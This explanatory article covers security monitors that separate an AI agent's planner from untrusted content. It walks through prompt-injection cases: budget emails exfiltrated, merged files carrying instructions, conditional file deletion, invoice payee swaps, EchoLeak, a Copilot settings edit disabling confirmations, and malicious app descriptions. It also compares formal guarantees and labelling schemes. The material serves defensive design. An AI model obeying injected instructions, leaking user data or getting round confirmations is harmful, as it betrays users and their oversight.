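# Security monitors that keep untrusted content out of an AI agent's plans

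## What the monitor does and what it defends against

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's request by choosing among tools, which let it search a mailbox, open a file, load a web page or send a message. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read during its task, and the model follows them as if the user had written them.

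One defence splits the agent into a planner and an executor. The planner, usually a language model, decides the next step, and the executor carries it out by calling a tool or a separate model. A security monitor sits between them and consists of ordinary trusted code, with no model. To keep untrusted content from changing the plan, the monitor allows or refuses each read, step or action. Untrusted content is any data an attacker could have written or altered, and anything derived from that data.

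### The agent loop

Most agents have no such split. Simon Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) describes the simple loop they usually run. The developer tells the model that, to call a tool, it should print an agreed pattern of text. Ordinary code scans the output for that pattern, runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt, which the model uses to choose its next step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains ReAct, a widespread version of this loop in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, receives an observation and repeats. Agents that operate a web browser work the same way, with the state of the page as the observation.

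Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, write the loop as two operations. For a request q, the agent generates step number i and then runs it:

sᵢ ← M(q, s₁…sᵢ₋₁, o₁…oᵢ₋₁)

oᵢ ← wᵢ(xᵢ)

M is the language model. Each step consists of a tool or model w and an input x, and running the step produces an output o. The loop ends when M produces an end step. The sequence of steps for one request is the execution trace. M assigns a probability to each possible next step, and the next step is sampled from those probabilities.

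The weakness is that M takes every earlier output as input along with the request, so an email that arrives in o₁ can shift the probabilities of s₂ and of everything after it. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, keeps the user's request and the observations from the environment as separate components of the agent's context, but a single function then turns the whole context into one model input, which loses the distinction between user and stranger.

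Labelling the parts of the prompt does not restore the boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) points out that the markers for a system message or a user's turn are themselves text, so an attacker can type them.

### Three ways to take over the trace

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read the emails about company budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search returns three emails. Two are from coworkers and give budgets of $724 and $1,024. The third is from an attacker, with "Budgets" in the subject line and an instruction in the body to send all the budgets to the attacker's address. The agent should notify the manager, because $1,024 is over the limit. In an undefended agent, all three emails enter the prompt together, and the agent sends the private figures to the attacker.

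Restricting the agent to the tools the task needs would not have helped, because the task needs a tool that sends email. Wu and colleagues tested this case on SecGPT, using GPT-4 Turbo as the model. SecGPT is an earlier architecture that isolates third-party apps from one another and works out in advance which tools a request needs. Its list included reading and sending email, so SecGPT classed the malicious message as a benign request and the user authorised it. This was a single demonstration on a 2024 model, and it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed. But the flaw does not depend on the model, because the attacker used a permission the user had granted. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with greater permissions than their own into misusing them.

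The budget attack is what Wu and colleagues call a one-step compromise, because the agent goes wrong at the next step after reading the attacker's text. They also describe two slower forms of compromise.

In a chain-based compromise, the instruction first moves into something the user trusts. For example, a user asks the agent to append *medical.txt* to *clinical.txt* and send the merged file to a doctor. *medical.txt* comes from an external database, while *clinical.txt* holds the user's own patient observations. The agent merges the files without reading them. When it later opens the merged file to send it, it reads an instruction copied from *medical.txt* and sends patient data to the attacker. A defence that tracked only which original files were suspect would miss this, because the agent created the merged file itself.

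A conditional compromise takes effect only when a condition set by the attacker is met. For example, a user asks the agent to read *report.txt*, send it to Alice and then delete it. The report contains an instruction to delete every file in the directory, but only if the agent is about to delete something. The agent reads and sends the report normally, then follows the instruction when it reaches the third step. (In one of the paper's figure captions, the attacker inserts ransom text instead, but the main text and the tools in the experiment fit deletion.) Checking only the newest output before each step would therefore not be enough, because older outputs remain dangerous for as long as the planner can see them.

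### Planner, executor, monitor

All three attacks require the component that chooses the next step to read the attacker's words, and the split prevents this. Wu and colleagues observe that the language model in an ordinary agent both plans and executes, and that only execution requires access to everything.

Designs differ in how much the planner decides at once. In the pattern Del Rosario and colleagues describe, the planner writes the complete plan before any tool returns anything, and an executor, which can be a small model or plain code, carries it out. Wu and colleagues have the planner choose one step at a time, and it may look at earlier results as long as they come from trusted sources. This helps in the budget task, where whether to write to the manager depends on figures that nobody has until the first step has run.

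In their system, the monitor labels each email separately by its source after the search runs. When the planner prepares the second step, the monitor lets through the two coworkers' emails and withholds the third. The planner receives $724 and $1,024 and plans the notification. In the merged-file case, the new file counts as untrusted because one of its sources was. In the deletion case, the monitor withholds the report's text from the planner at every later step.

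The executor handles hostile text, and a model it calls may well follow instructions in that text. But the executor can use only the tool or model that the step names, on the inputs that the step lists. Wu and colleagues give the example of a web page containing instructions for any model summarising it to refuse. The user then gets no summary, but the page has not added a step to the trace.

### An old idea from operating systems

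In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that the hard threat to stop was a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write programs to seize control of the machine, rather than an outsider breaking in. The report's remedy is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

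Anderson sets three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because one that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must invoke it every time. If some programs escape the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard themselves.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

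The report applies these requirements to a Honeywell machine of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the machine failed the requirement that the monitor always be invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not solve the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

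For an agent, the language model takes the place of the untrusted program, and the stored outputs and tools take the place of the files and devices. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies Anderson's list to ARM, a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls. ARM runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and it applies four layers of deterministic rules, any one of which can deny a call. Under the paper's assumptions about deployment, it is also the only path between the model and the tool server. *Kairos* (2026) criticizes this last point. A monitor that watches a declared set of tools covers only what passes through those tools, so the designer is assuming that the monitor is always invoked, without a mechanism to enforce it. An agent that can write and run a script may have effects that bypass every tool-call check. Kairos places its monitor at the boundary of the isolated environment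 in which the agent runs, which both scripts and tool calls have to cross. The criticism seems right, and it suggests that the first step in judging a monitor is to list every route by which data enters the planner and every route by which effects leave the agent.

A reference monitor checks where incoming text came from, whereas a classifier reads the text and estimates whether it is malicious. The wording of the attacker's email therefore has no effect on the monitor's decision. Bhattarai and Vu compare this with older fixes in computing. A processor consults a permission table to determine whether memory is executable, rather than inferring it from the bytes. Similarly, a database that receives commands and user input through separate channels does not have to tell them apart by their appearance.

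Bhattarai and Vu also offer a theorem that an attacker can always forge content that crosses any boundary learned from content. Their proof is only a sketch, and it comes close to assuming its conclusion. A weaker claim still holds, which is that testing a classifier only shows how it did against the attacks someone tried. A detector that missed one attack in ten thousand would still give no protection against an attacker who finds that one. Anderson made the same complaint about the "tiger teams" that the military paid to break into its own systems, because a team's failure to break in leaves the security of the system unknown.

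The monitor enforces its rule with certainty, but the rule is coarse because it judges an email by its source rather than its content. It withholds an honest budget email from an unfamiliar supplier as well as an attacker's, and it passes a hostile email sent from a coworker's compromised account. How much these errors matter depends on how well the system labels its sources.

### Where the design comes from

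Most of these ideas are decades old. Biba's integrity models, from the 1970s, give every program and every piece of data a level of trustworthiness. The "low-water mark" version assumes, according to lecture notes from Purdue University, that a program does not introduce bad information on its own but that what it reads may contaminate it. Wu and colleagues assume nearly the same about language models. They trust a model on trusted input and consider it open to compromise as soon as it reads anything else. Denning's lattice model of 1976 supplied an ordering of labels and a rule for combining them. Under such a rule, the merged medical file can be no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy part.

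In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined what it means for one part of a system to have no influence on another, a property called noninterference. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, says that one security domain does not interfere with another if none of its actions can affect the outputs the other later receives. Wu and colleagues adapt this to plans by requiring that untrusted content not change the probability of any execution trace.

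Willison brought the separation to language models in April 2023. He proposed pairing a privileged model, which has tools but never reads untrusted content, with a quarantined model, which reads that content but has no tools. A Controller, which is regular software, passes data between them. To summarise an email, the privileged model requests the latest message, and the Controller stores it in a variable and returns only the variable's name. The privileged model then requests a summary of that variable from the quarantined model. The Controller stores the summary in a second variable and displays it when the privileged model instructs it to. The privileged model receives the quarantined model's output directly only if the Controller can verify it, as with a choice from a fixed set of categories.

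This scheme does not trust the quarantined model. Willison expects it to misbehave at any moment, and *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a formal treatment of the pattern, lets the attacker choose the model's answers. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it makes assistants hard to build and one leak of untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. Two years later he credited CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, with fixing a flaw in the proposal. The 2024 design of Wu and colleagues has the same starting point, but its planner may read the real content of an item if that item's label permits it.

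### What the attacker can and cannot do

Disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the attacker, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). In the threat model the paper calls standard, the attacker controls at least one untrusted channel, knows the design including the defence, and can revise the attack after each failure, but does not control the model's weights or the enforcement layer. The system prompt and the user's own input are trusted. Everything else is untrusted, including emails, files, web pages, the agent's stored memory and the output of other agents. *CounterSteer* (2026) also assumes that the attacker cannot control the tool descriptions or the model's settings.

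There is less agreement on how badly the model itself may behave. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tests against five attackers, ranging from a naive one to a fully compromised model that obeys every injected instruction and tries every attack in the library. The harshest assumption is the useful one for a monitor, because a guarantee that depends on the model sometimes resisting is no longer a guarantee about the monitor. This assumption does not require a malicious model. *AgentSecBench* (2026) describes the model as a randomised component whose observations an adversary can write.

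The monitor's weakest assumption is that the user's request can be trusted. Willison notes that an attacker may persuade a user to paste hostile text into the request, and the monitor would then treat it as the user's own. *AttriGuard* (2026) excludes a related case, in which the user tells the agent to complete whatever is on a to-do list that an attacker can edit. The attacker doesn't need to trick anyone in that case, because the user has let whoever edits the list decide what the agent does. A monitor that keeps the list from the planner would block the task, while one that lets it through would be doing what the user asked.

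The usual threat model also assumes that the monitor and the tools work correctly. Wu and colleagues leave flaws in the tools to ordinary software security and assume that the connections between components are secure. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* also excludes covert channels, which are hidden ways of passing information that no check monitors. Both threat models exclude denial of service. In the budget task, an attacker might make the search fail, and the manager would then never hear about the $1,024. Under either threat model, that failure alone would not be a breach, though the user might consider it one.

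## Deciding what the monitor must guarantee

"Keeping untrusted content out of the plan" can refer to several different guarantees, and a monitor that provides one may let through an attack that another would stop. Wu and colleagues give the most literal version, which they call execution-trace non-compromise.

### Execution-trace non-compromise

Let Q be all the information the agent can reach while it works on a request, such as the user's mailbox, files and web pages. Each item x in Q has an integrity label I(x), which records how far the user trusts its sources. The trust bound ι separates trusted from untrusted data, and I(x) ⊑ ι means that x falls on the trusted side. The trusted part of Q is then

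Q|ι = {x ∈ Q : I(x) ⊑ ι}

Two information sets are equivalent at ι, written Q₁ ≃ι Q₂, when Q₁|ι = Q₂|ι. They agree on everything trusted and may differ in any way elsewhere. An agent satisfies execution-trace non-compromise if, for every request q and every trace π,

if Q₁ ≃ι Q₂, then Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

The guarantee for the budget task compares two versions of the mailbox. Both hold the same two emails from coworkers, but the third email is the attacker's in one version and a harmless newsletter in the other. The agent must be exactly as likely to take any given sequence of steps with the first mailbox as with the second. The planner may still be random or plan badly, but the attacker cannot change these probabilities. Testing cannot establish that the probabilities are exactly equal, so a builder has to prove it from the design, as Wu and colleagues do for theirs.

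The property leaves the data open to attack. In Wu and colleagues' format, a step refers to earlier results by number, so "summarise the output of step 1" is the same step whatever that output contains. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise a supplier's email and send the summary to the manager. If an attacker wrote the email, both steps still run as planned, but the attacker controls what the manager reads. Wu and colleagues accept this, arguing that an attacker who cannot change the plan can do far less damage. That is probably right for most tasks, but in this one the attacker may only want the manager to read a false figure.

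Keeping untrusted content out of the plan does not protect secrets either. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that plans to read the user's private notes and a stranger's email, have a quarantined model draft a reply from both, and send the reply. An injection in the email makes the quarantined model quote the notes in its draft, so the agent sends them to the stranger even though it takes only the steps the planner chose.

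### Why noninterference is too strict

A builder could close both gaps by protecting everything the agent does, including the arguments of each call and whatever an outsider can observe. This guarantee, called full noninterference, requires both integrity, meaning that no untrusted input may influence a trusted output, and confidentiality, meaning that nothing the attacker sees may depend on the user's secrets. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, treats the two as complementary, with Bell and LaPadula's classic confidentiality model as the counterpart to Biba's integrity model.

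Useful agents violate both halves by design. An agent told to pay an invoice pays the amount on the invoice, which a stranger wrote. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests from anyone lets a stranger's email determine whether it replies, and the reply reveals the user's availability. Neither case involves an attack. Execution-trace non-compromise, though weaker, also rejects the calendar assistant, because the assistant replies to some emails and not others.

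The traditional remedy is to write exceptions. Declassification lets the program release specified secrets, and endorsement lets it treat specified untrusted data as trusted. *AgentSecBench* similarly uses "noninterference with permitted leakage", which separates useful dependence on authorised content from dependence on instructions or secrets hidden in it. Dongol objects that someone has to write the release policy for each task, and that such a policy describes what the agent may release rather than what an injection adds.

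Exceptions also weaken the guarantee wherever the agent uses them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language for agent programs, with a noninterference theory. Its security guarantee holds for plans that endorse nothing, even if an attacker fully controls the model, provided the tool library labels its sources correctly and keeps its checks in place. Endorsing untrusted data lets it past the checks, and both attacks that succeeded in the paper's tests worked this way. A careless planner can endorse any amount of untrusted data unless the surrounding software restricts it.

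Noninterference can still serve as a standard for evaluating monitors. *PACE* (2026), which checks an agent's tool calls, uses a probabilistic version. If two situations differ only in a secret, no observer should be able to tell their outgoing data apart beyond a small tolerance δ. The paper describes how far PACE falls short of this standard.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Dongol replaces the written policy with a comparison to a reference agent. This agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The model still reads that content as data, so it can summarise an email or recognise a meeting request. An attack counts against the real agent only if the attacker gains something the reference agent would never have given.

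Relative security applies this to confidentiality. Write Act(r) for the content the attacker supplies during a run r and Obs(r) for what the attacker observes. Two runs form a leak when

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same thing but sees different things because the user's secrets differ. The agent is relatively secure if, for each of its leaks, the reference agent also has a leak between the same two sets of secrets, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs. The attacker may send the reference agent a different input to cause that leak.

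In Dongol's Meeting Reply example, Alice authorises her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email orders the agent to send the calendar without requesting a meeting, and the agent obeys. This is a leak, because the reply to the same email depends on what is in the calendar. But the agent is relatively secure, because the attacker learned nothing they couldn't have got from the reference agent with a genuine meeting request. That verdict covers only this one injection. Alice might still reasonably complain, since she authorised replies only to meeting requests.

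In the Reset Code example, the agent also holds a private reset code left over from another task, and the injection contains an instruction to include the code in the agent's reply. No email makes the reference agent send that code, so relative security fails.

A builder can use the comparison to limit what an agent discloses. If the reference agent reveals nothing beyond the calendar, neither does any relatively secure agent with the same plan and monitor. The builder checks the limit on the reference agent, where injections have no effect, and Dongol's theorem extends it to the real agent.

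Relative security can allow an injection to disclose a secret outright. Suppose the plan lets outsiders guess a secret and tells them whether they guessed correctly, and an injection makes the agent email them the secret itself. The definition accepts this because, for any two possible secrets, an outsider could already have told them apart through the reference agent by guessing one of them. But the email reveals at once what could otherwise take a great many guesses. Dongol offers a stricter form, uniform relative security, which rejects the attack because the reference agent's input may depend on the attacker's input but not on the secret.

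Removing a tool can also make an agent count as less secure. If the plan emails a secret to the attacker by design, an injected web request carrying the same secret discloses nothing new. Once the monitor removes the email tool, the reference agent no longer discloses the secret, so the web request counts as a leak.

### The four invoices

Dongol's companion paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, extends the comparison to what the agent does. For each run, write T(r) for the trusted inputs, such as the user's task, and TE(r) for the full record of trusted inputs and effects in the order they occurred. An effect is any tool request that the monitor allows. An agent has relative integrity if

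whenever T(r₁) = T(r₂) and TE(r₁) ≠ TE(r₂), the reference agent can produce both records

If two runs have the same trusted inputs but the agent behaves differently, something else, normally the attacker's content, changed what it did. The reference agent must then be able to behave the same way when given some untrusted content.

The paper's main example is the request "pay the invoice in Bob's latest email". The plan makes one payment, to the payee and for the amount on the invoice. Four invoices test an agent that obeys whatever it reads, with Mallory as the attacker:

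| Invoice | What the obedient agent does | Can the reference agent do the same? | Relative integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pays as stated | Yes, from the same invoice | Accepts |
| Adds an order to change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Yes, from an invoice with Mallory in the payee field | Accepts |
| Adds an order to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Pays twice | No, the plan pays once | Rejects |
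| Adds an order to delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays, then deletes | No, the plan never deletes | Rejects |

The changed payee is a successful attack in ordinary terms. Relative integrity allows it because an attacker who can write the invoice can put Mallory's name in the payee field without injecting any instructions. The weakness is that the plan pays whoever the invoice names. A list of approved payees would fix this weakness, which would remain even if the agent resisted every injected instruction.

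This reasoning assumes that the attacker can write the payee field. If Bob's accounting software fills in the payee and the attacker can only add a comment underneath, obeying the comment gives the attacker influence over the payment that they didn't already have. Relative integrity would still accept the payment, because its definition lets the reference agent read any untrusted content. A builder in this position should treat the payee field as a separate trusted input if it can be authenticated.

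A banking task from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of injection attacks, is a version of the third invoice. The user asks the agent to pay a bill that also contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. The agent makes two payments and the reference agent makes only one, so relative integrity fails. A payee list stops this attack, but it would not stop an injection that makes the agent pay a listed company a second time.

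The order of events matters too. Suppose an injection delays a payment until after the user cancels it. The inputs and effects are the same as in a run where the payment went through before the cancellation, and only their order differs. Relative integrity catches this because it compares the whole record, including the order.

However, an agent passes if it pays both Bob and Mallory regardless of what the invoice contains. The attacker's content never changes what the agent does, so the paper classifies the fault as a bug in the agent rather than a vulnerability to injection. This agent fails a stricter variant, which requires the reference agent to reproduce every run.

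Randomness causes a different problem, because the paper's agents are deterministic once the attacker has made its choices. Relative integrity would reject a real model that occasionally, at random, paid twice regardless of the invoice's contents. Execution-trace non-compromise compares probabilities, so it would accept that model as long as the attacker could not change how often it paid twice.

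### EchoLeak, CVE-2025-53773 and the support desk

Two published attacks show why a builder needs both relative security and relative integrity. In EchoLeak, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put the user's data into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's software fetched the image through an allowed Teams address, which forwarded the request to the attacker. Relative security fails because, with the same email, different user data changes Copilot's image request but would not change the reference agent's. Relative integrity holds because Copilot's answers could include images anyway and an honest email could have contained that exact address. If the plan allowed only text answers, relative integrity would fail as well.

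CVE-2025-53773 has the opposite result. GitHub Copilot's agent mode asked the user before running terminal commands but could edit workspace files without asking, including one with a setting that turned off every confirmation. An injection in a source file made the agent change that setting and then run a command. The reported command started a calculator, which revealed nothing, so relative security holds. The reference agent never runs the command, so relative integrity fails. Since version 1.104, Visual Studio Code's agent asks the user before editing workspace settings files, which closes this route in the paper's model.

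Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified these verdicts, but they apply to simplified models of the products. The EchoLeak model omits the injection classifier and the link filtering that the real attack had to get past.

An agent can pass both tests and still be seriously flawed. In another of the paper's examples, a support desk must verify customers before discussing their orders. Under the plan, a quarantined model receives the customer's email and the correct credential, and checks whether the email contains it. An attacker who does not know the credential claims to have been verified already, and the model accepts the claim. Relative security holds because the reference agent also confirms whether an email contains the credential. Relative integrity holds because an honest customer gets the same reply. But the attacker's email works for every customer, which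 no single email can do with the reference agent.

Relative robustness catches this. It requires both relative integrity and that the reference agent reproduce each leak in runs with the same trusted inputs and effects. It is strictly stronger than relative security and relative integrity together.

The paper tested the same weakness on recorded answers from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guarded accounts with prompts containing an access code. One short input broke 43 of the 77 otherwise working defences on which players had tried it. The data predate 2025, so the rate describes older models, but it is still easy to make the mistake of asking a model to decide who has authenticated. In the repaired support desk, the model only extracts the credential from the email and ordinary code checks it, so relative robustness holds however the model behaves.

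### Control flow and data flow

Many designs instead use the terms control-flow integrity and data-flow integrity. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having control-flow integrity if every action it executes belongs to the plan authorised in advance. The agent has data-flow integrity if untrusted data cannot influence which authorised branch runs or set the security-critical arguments of an action. The third and fourth invoices break control-flow integrity. The second leaves it intact but breaks data-flow integrity if the builder counts the payee as security-critical, which seems hard to avoid for a payment.

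The distinction matters most when a plan contains branches. Suppose the plan approves an expense claim if the receipt matches and flags it otherwise. An attacker with a forged receipt gets the approval without giving the agent any instructions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the dual-model pattern to agents that operate a screen, named this attack "branch steering". Control-flow integrity allows it because both branches are in the plan. Relative integrity also allows it, because a reference agent that read the forged receipt faithfully would take the same branch. Execution-trace non-compromise rules it out, but it also rules out any plan whose steps depend on what the receipt shows.

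Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of such attacks. On the cases that ordinary computer-use agents could run, the attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against a plain dual-model agent and 94.4% against an agent with no separation, so separating the planner from the reader gave very little protection here. The 89.5% figure covers more than steering, because nine of the cases tried to add an action outside the plan, which the dual-model pattern is supposed to prevent. Of those nine, 89% succeeded.

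Papers use these terms differently, so two systems described as providing data-flow integrity may protect against different things. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses "data flow integrity" for a rule that stops sensitive data from reaching unauthorised destinations, which mainly protects confidentiality. Its separate rule of instruction integrity, which requires every action to trace back to an authenticated user's instruction, is closer to control-flow integrity.

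### Choosing a guarantee

The choice depends mainly on which of the agent's decisions must depend on untrusted content. If the sequence of steps never needs to, as when an agent files documents or summarises a fixed set of pages, execution-trace non-compromise fits well. It requires labels on the data but no model of ideal behaviour. The builder should still fix the recipient of any message and restrict what private data can go into it, since the property protects neither.

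If strangers' content has to affect what the agent does, as with invoices and meeting requests, the relative properties are more realistic. They require a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no plan for a reference agent to follow. The builder also has to examine the plan carefully, since the real agent may do anything the reference agent can be induced to do.

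*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* recommends proving robustness directly, because that one proof establishes all three relative properties and covers cases like the support desk. But robustness can be too strict. The paper constructs an agent that fails it only because an attacker would need two separate runs of the reference agent to learn a secret and then cause the same message.

Payments and other actions that are hard to undo need data-flow integrity for their critical arguments, whichever property covers the rest. This usually means a rule for each tool, such as paying only the user's existing contacts. *SPA* warns that the guarantee then depends on every tool's policy being correct and complete. Relative integrity reduces the work somewhat. If the builder puts the contacts check in the plan and verifies it on the reference agent, the check also holds for every run of the real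 agent whose behaviour the attacker can change.

The builder must also specify what the attacker can see. In one of Dongol's examples, a private setting determines whether the monitor permits a certain tool. The agent is secure if the monitor refuses silently, but an attacker who can see an error message learns the setting.

None of these properties requires the agent to be useful. A monitor that refuses every call satisfies all three relative ones, so the specification needs to list the tasks that must succeed as well as the attacks that must fail. The four invoices, rewritten for the agent's own tools, are a good start on both lists. The ordinary invoice has to go through, and a builder who also needs the monitor to block the changed payee cannot rely on relative integrity alone.

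## Labelling data, tools and stored results

All of these guarantees depend on sorting the agent's inputs correctly into trusted and untrusted. A monitor sorts them with labels, so one wrong label can undo an otherwise sound design.

### The lattice and the join rule

In the design of Wu and colleagues, an ordering ⊑ ranks the integrity labels. I(x) ⊑ I(y) means that x is at least as trustworthy as y, so lower labels are better. The labels form a lattice, which means, among other things, that any two of them have a join, written ⊔. The join is the lowest label that is at or above both. When the agent combines x and y into something new, z, the monitor assigns

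I(z) = I(x) ⊔ I(y)

Labels at or below the trust bound ι count as trusted, and it follows from the definition of a join that

I(x) ⊔ I(y) ⊑ ι exactly when I(x) ⊑ ι and I(y) ⊑ ι

Combined data is therefore trusted only if every source is, so an attacker can't improve a text's label by getting the agent to mix it with more trusted material. The proof that the system satisfies execution-trace non-compromise depends on this property. If the attacker's text had gone into an output with a trusted label, the text's own label would be at or below the output's, and so at or below ι, which would mean the text was trusted from the start.

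Wu and colleagues' experiments use only two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U and ι = T. The file-merging attack shows the rule at work, with *clinical.txt* as the user's own file and *medical.txt* as the external one:

- I(*clinical.txt*) = T
- I(*medical.txt*) = U
- I(*integrated.txt*) = T ⊔ U = U

The merging tool also returns a short message confirming that the merge worked, and the monitor labels this message T. The planner can therefore read the message and plan to send *integrated.txt* by name, but the monitor blocks the planner from reading the file's contents.

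The paper's main text treats *clinical.txt* as trusted, but Appendix B.3 lists it as untrusted. "Trusted" is probably the intended label. The merged file is untrusted either way, so the demonstration still works. The label would matter if a user asked the agent to decide something from *clinical.txt* alone, because under the appendix's label the planner could not read the user's own notes.

The same rule covers anything a model produces, so a quarantined model's summary of an untrusted email is untrusted, however harmless it looks. *SPA* also applies this rule, and adds a second label for confidentiality. Combining data lowers its integrity and raises its confidentiality, so a report that draws on private notes and a public web page is both private and untrusted. *SPA* reverses the order of the integrity labels, putting untrusted data at the bottom, and combines them by taking the greatest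 lower bound instead of the join. The two conventions are equivalent, but a builder who mixed them up would trust any combined data that had at least one trusted source.

### Who sets the labels

Wu and colleagues treat the planner, executor, monitor, models and tools as trusted by default, along with information that originates in them, such as their settings. The trust bound defaults to the label of the user's request, so the planner may read only information that is at least as trustworthy as that request. All other information is untrusted by default, but users can override this for particular sources, for example by trusting email from coworkers. The system loads each user's settings when they log in.

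Without that override, the budget task would fail. The monitor would withhold all three emails, so the plan could not account for the fact that one budget was over $1,000. Someone therefore has to write a configuration before the agent is very useful.

Builders can reduce the work of labelling by taking labels from existing records. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, present FlowSeal, a system that stops agents from disclosing private data. It uses the sender fields of emails, the access lists of documents and the user's contacts, and the user can also register records by hand. FlowSeal sorts potential recipients into trusted, untrusted and unknown, and checks message content only for the unknown group. These labels protect confidentiality, and builders can't simply reuse them to protect integrity. An access list may show who can read a document but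 not who could have edited it, and someone in the user's contacts may have no authority to give the agent instructions.

The tools in Wu and colleagues' case studies get their labels in several ways:

| Tool | What it produces | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Email search | A list of emails | One per email, set by its sender |
| File reader | The contents of a file | The label configured for that file |
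| File merger | A confirmation and a new file | T for the confirmation, the join of the sources for the file |
| File deletion, email sending | A confirmation | T |

The first row doesn't follow from the join rule if the rule covers only a tool's inputs. The planner writes the search terms for an email search, so every email in the results would be labelled trusted. A tool that fetches data from outside therefore needs a label for that data. *SPA* gives each tool an output baseline, which the checker combines with the labels of the inputs. A web search with an untrusted baseline returns untrusted results even for a trusted query. Builders should probably make "untrusted" the default baseline for new tools, since forgetting to set one would otherwise give strangers' text a trusted label.

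Confirmation messages also need care. The file merger's message includes the new file's name, which is safe because the planner chose that name. A tool that repeated an email's subject line in its confirmation would pass the attacker's words to the planner under a T label.

Another choice is how much data one label covers. Wu and colleagues considered labelling each tool output as a whole, but a single hostile email would then make the monitor withhold the coworkers' budgets too. They label each item separately instead, although an attacker may still crowd trusted emails out of a search that returns a limited number of results. FIDES is coarser and, according to *SPA*, keeps one label for everything its planner has seen. *SPA* suggests labelling individual fields as future work, which would help with the invoice whose payee field Bob's accounting software filled in.

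Labels also affect what an evaluation measures. Wu and colleagues tested their system on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 injection cases, and labelled every tool output untrusted. No attack succeeded with any of the four models they tried. In comparison, 28.7% of the basic attacks and 44.5% of the strengthened ones succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. In the usefulness tests, they labelled every tool output trusted. The monitor therefore withheld all tool outputs when they measured security and none when they measured usefulness. Only the budget and file-merging cases mix trusted and untrusted data, as a real mailbox does.

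### When the attacker writes the tool description

A planner chooses tools by reading their names and descriptions, which Wu and colleagues count as trusted. That is reasonable if one company supplies all the tools, but less so if users install apps from unknown developers. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026) distinguishes two threat models. In the weak model, an attacker controls what an app does and returns, but its description and schema (the declared form of its inputs and outputs) are honest. In the strong model, the attacker also writes the description and schema. According to *ACE*, the design of Wu and colleagues protects the plan only in the weak model.

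They demonstrated three attacks on IsolateGPT, the published version of SecGPT. In each, a user asks for a taxi fare and has two apps installed, the honest MetroHail and the malicious QuickRide:

- In the planner manipulation attack, QuickRide's description contains an instruction to leave MetroHail out of the plan. The planner obeys, and the user sees only QuickRide's fare.
- In the execution flow disruption attack, QuickRide's output claims that fare apps are compromised. The agent stops before running MetroHail and reports a vague technical problem.
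- In the execution manager hijack, QuickRide's output makes the agent report an inflated fare for MetroHail.

The last two depend on a model reading an app's output, which labels on outputs can prevent. These labels don't protect against the manipulated description, because the planner reads it before any tool has run. Labelling the descriptions untrusted and withholding them would leave the planner with no tools to choose from.

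ACE avoids this by planning in two stages. An abstract planner receives only the user's request. It invents the apps that the task seems to need, whether or not such apps exist, and gives each a name, a description and types for its inputs and outputs. It then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that calls these apps. For a request to summarise a file, it might invent a document loader and a text summariser.

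A concrete planner then finds an installed app to stand in for each invented one. It first discards installed apps whose descriptions score too low on a numerical measure of similarity to the invented app's. A model judges each remaining pair separately, so QuickRide's description can't make the model reject MetroHail. The model also works out how to translate between the two apps' inputs and outputs. If several assignments would work, ACE prefers the one that needs the fewest privileges, such as network or file access. It rejects any assignment that would send data to an app without clearance for it. The program then runs with each app in its own container.

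A malicious app still has some influence. The matching model reads its description, so the developer can write one that matches well. Each invented app is matched to exactly one installed app, so QuickRide could take MetroHail's place. Developers declare their own apps' privileges, so a fare app that declares very few might have an advantage. Once chosen, it can quote any fare, but it can't add a step to the program.

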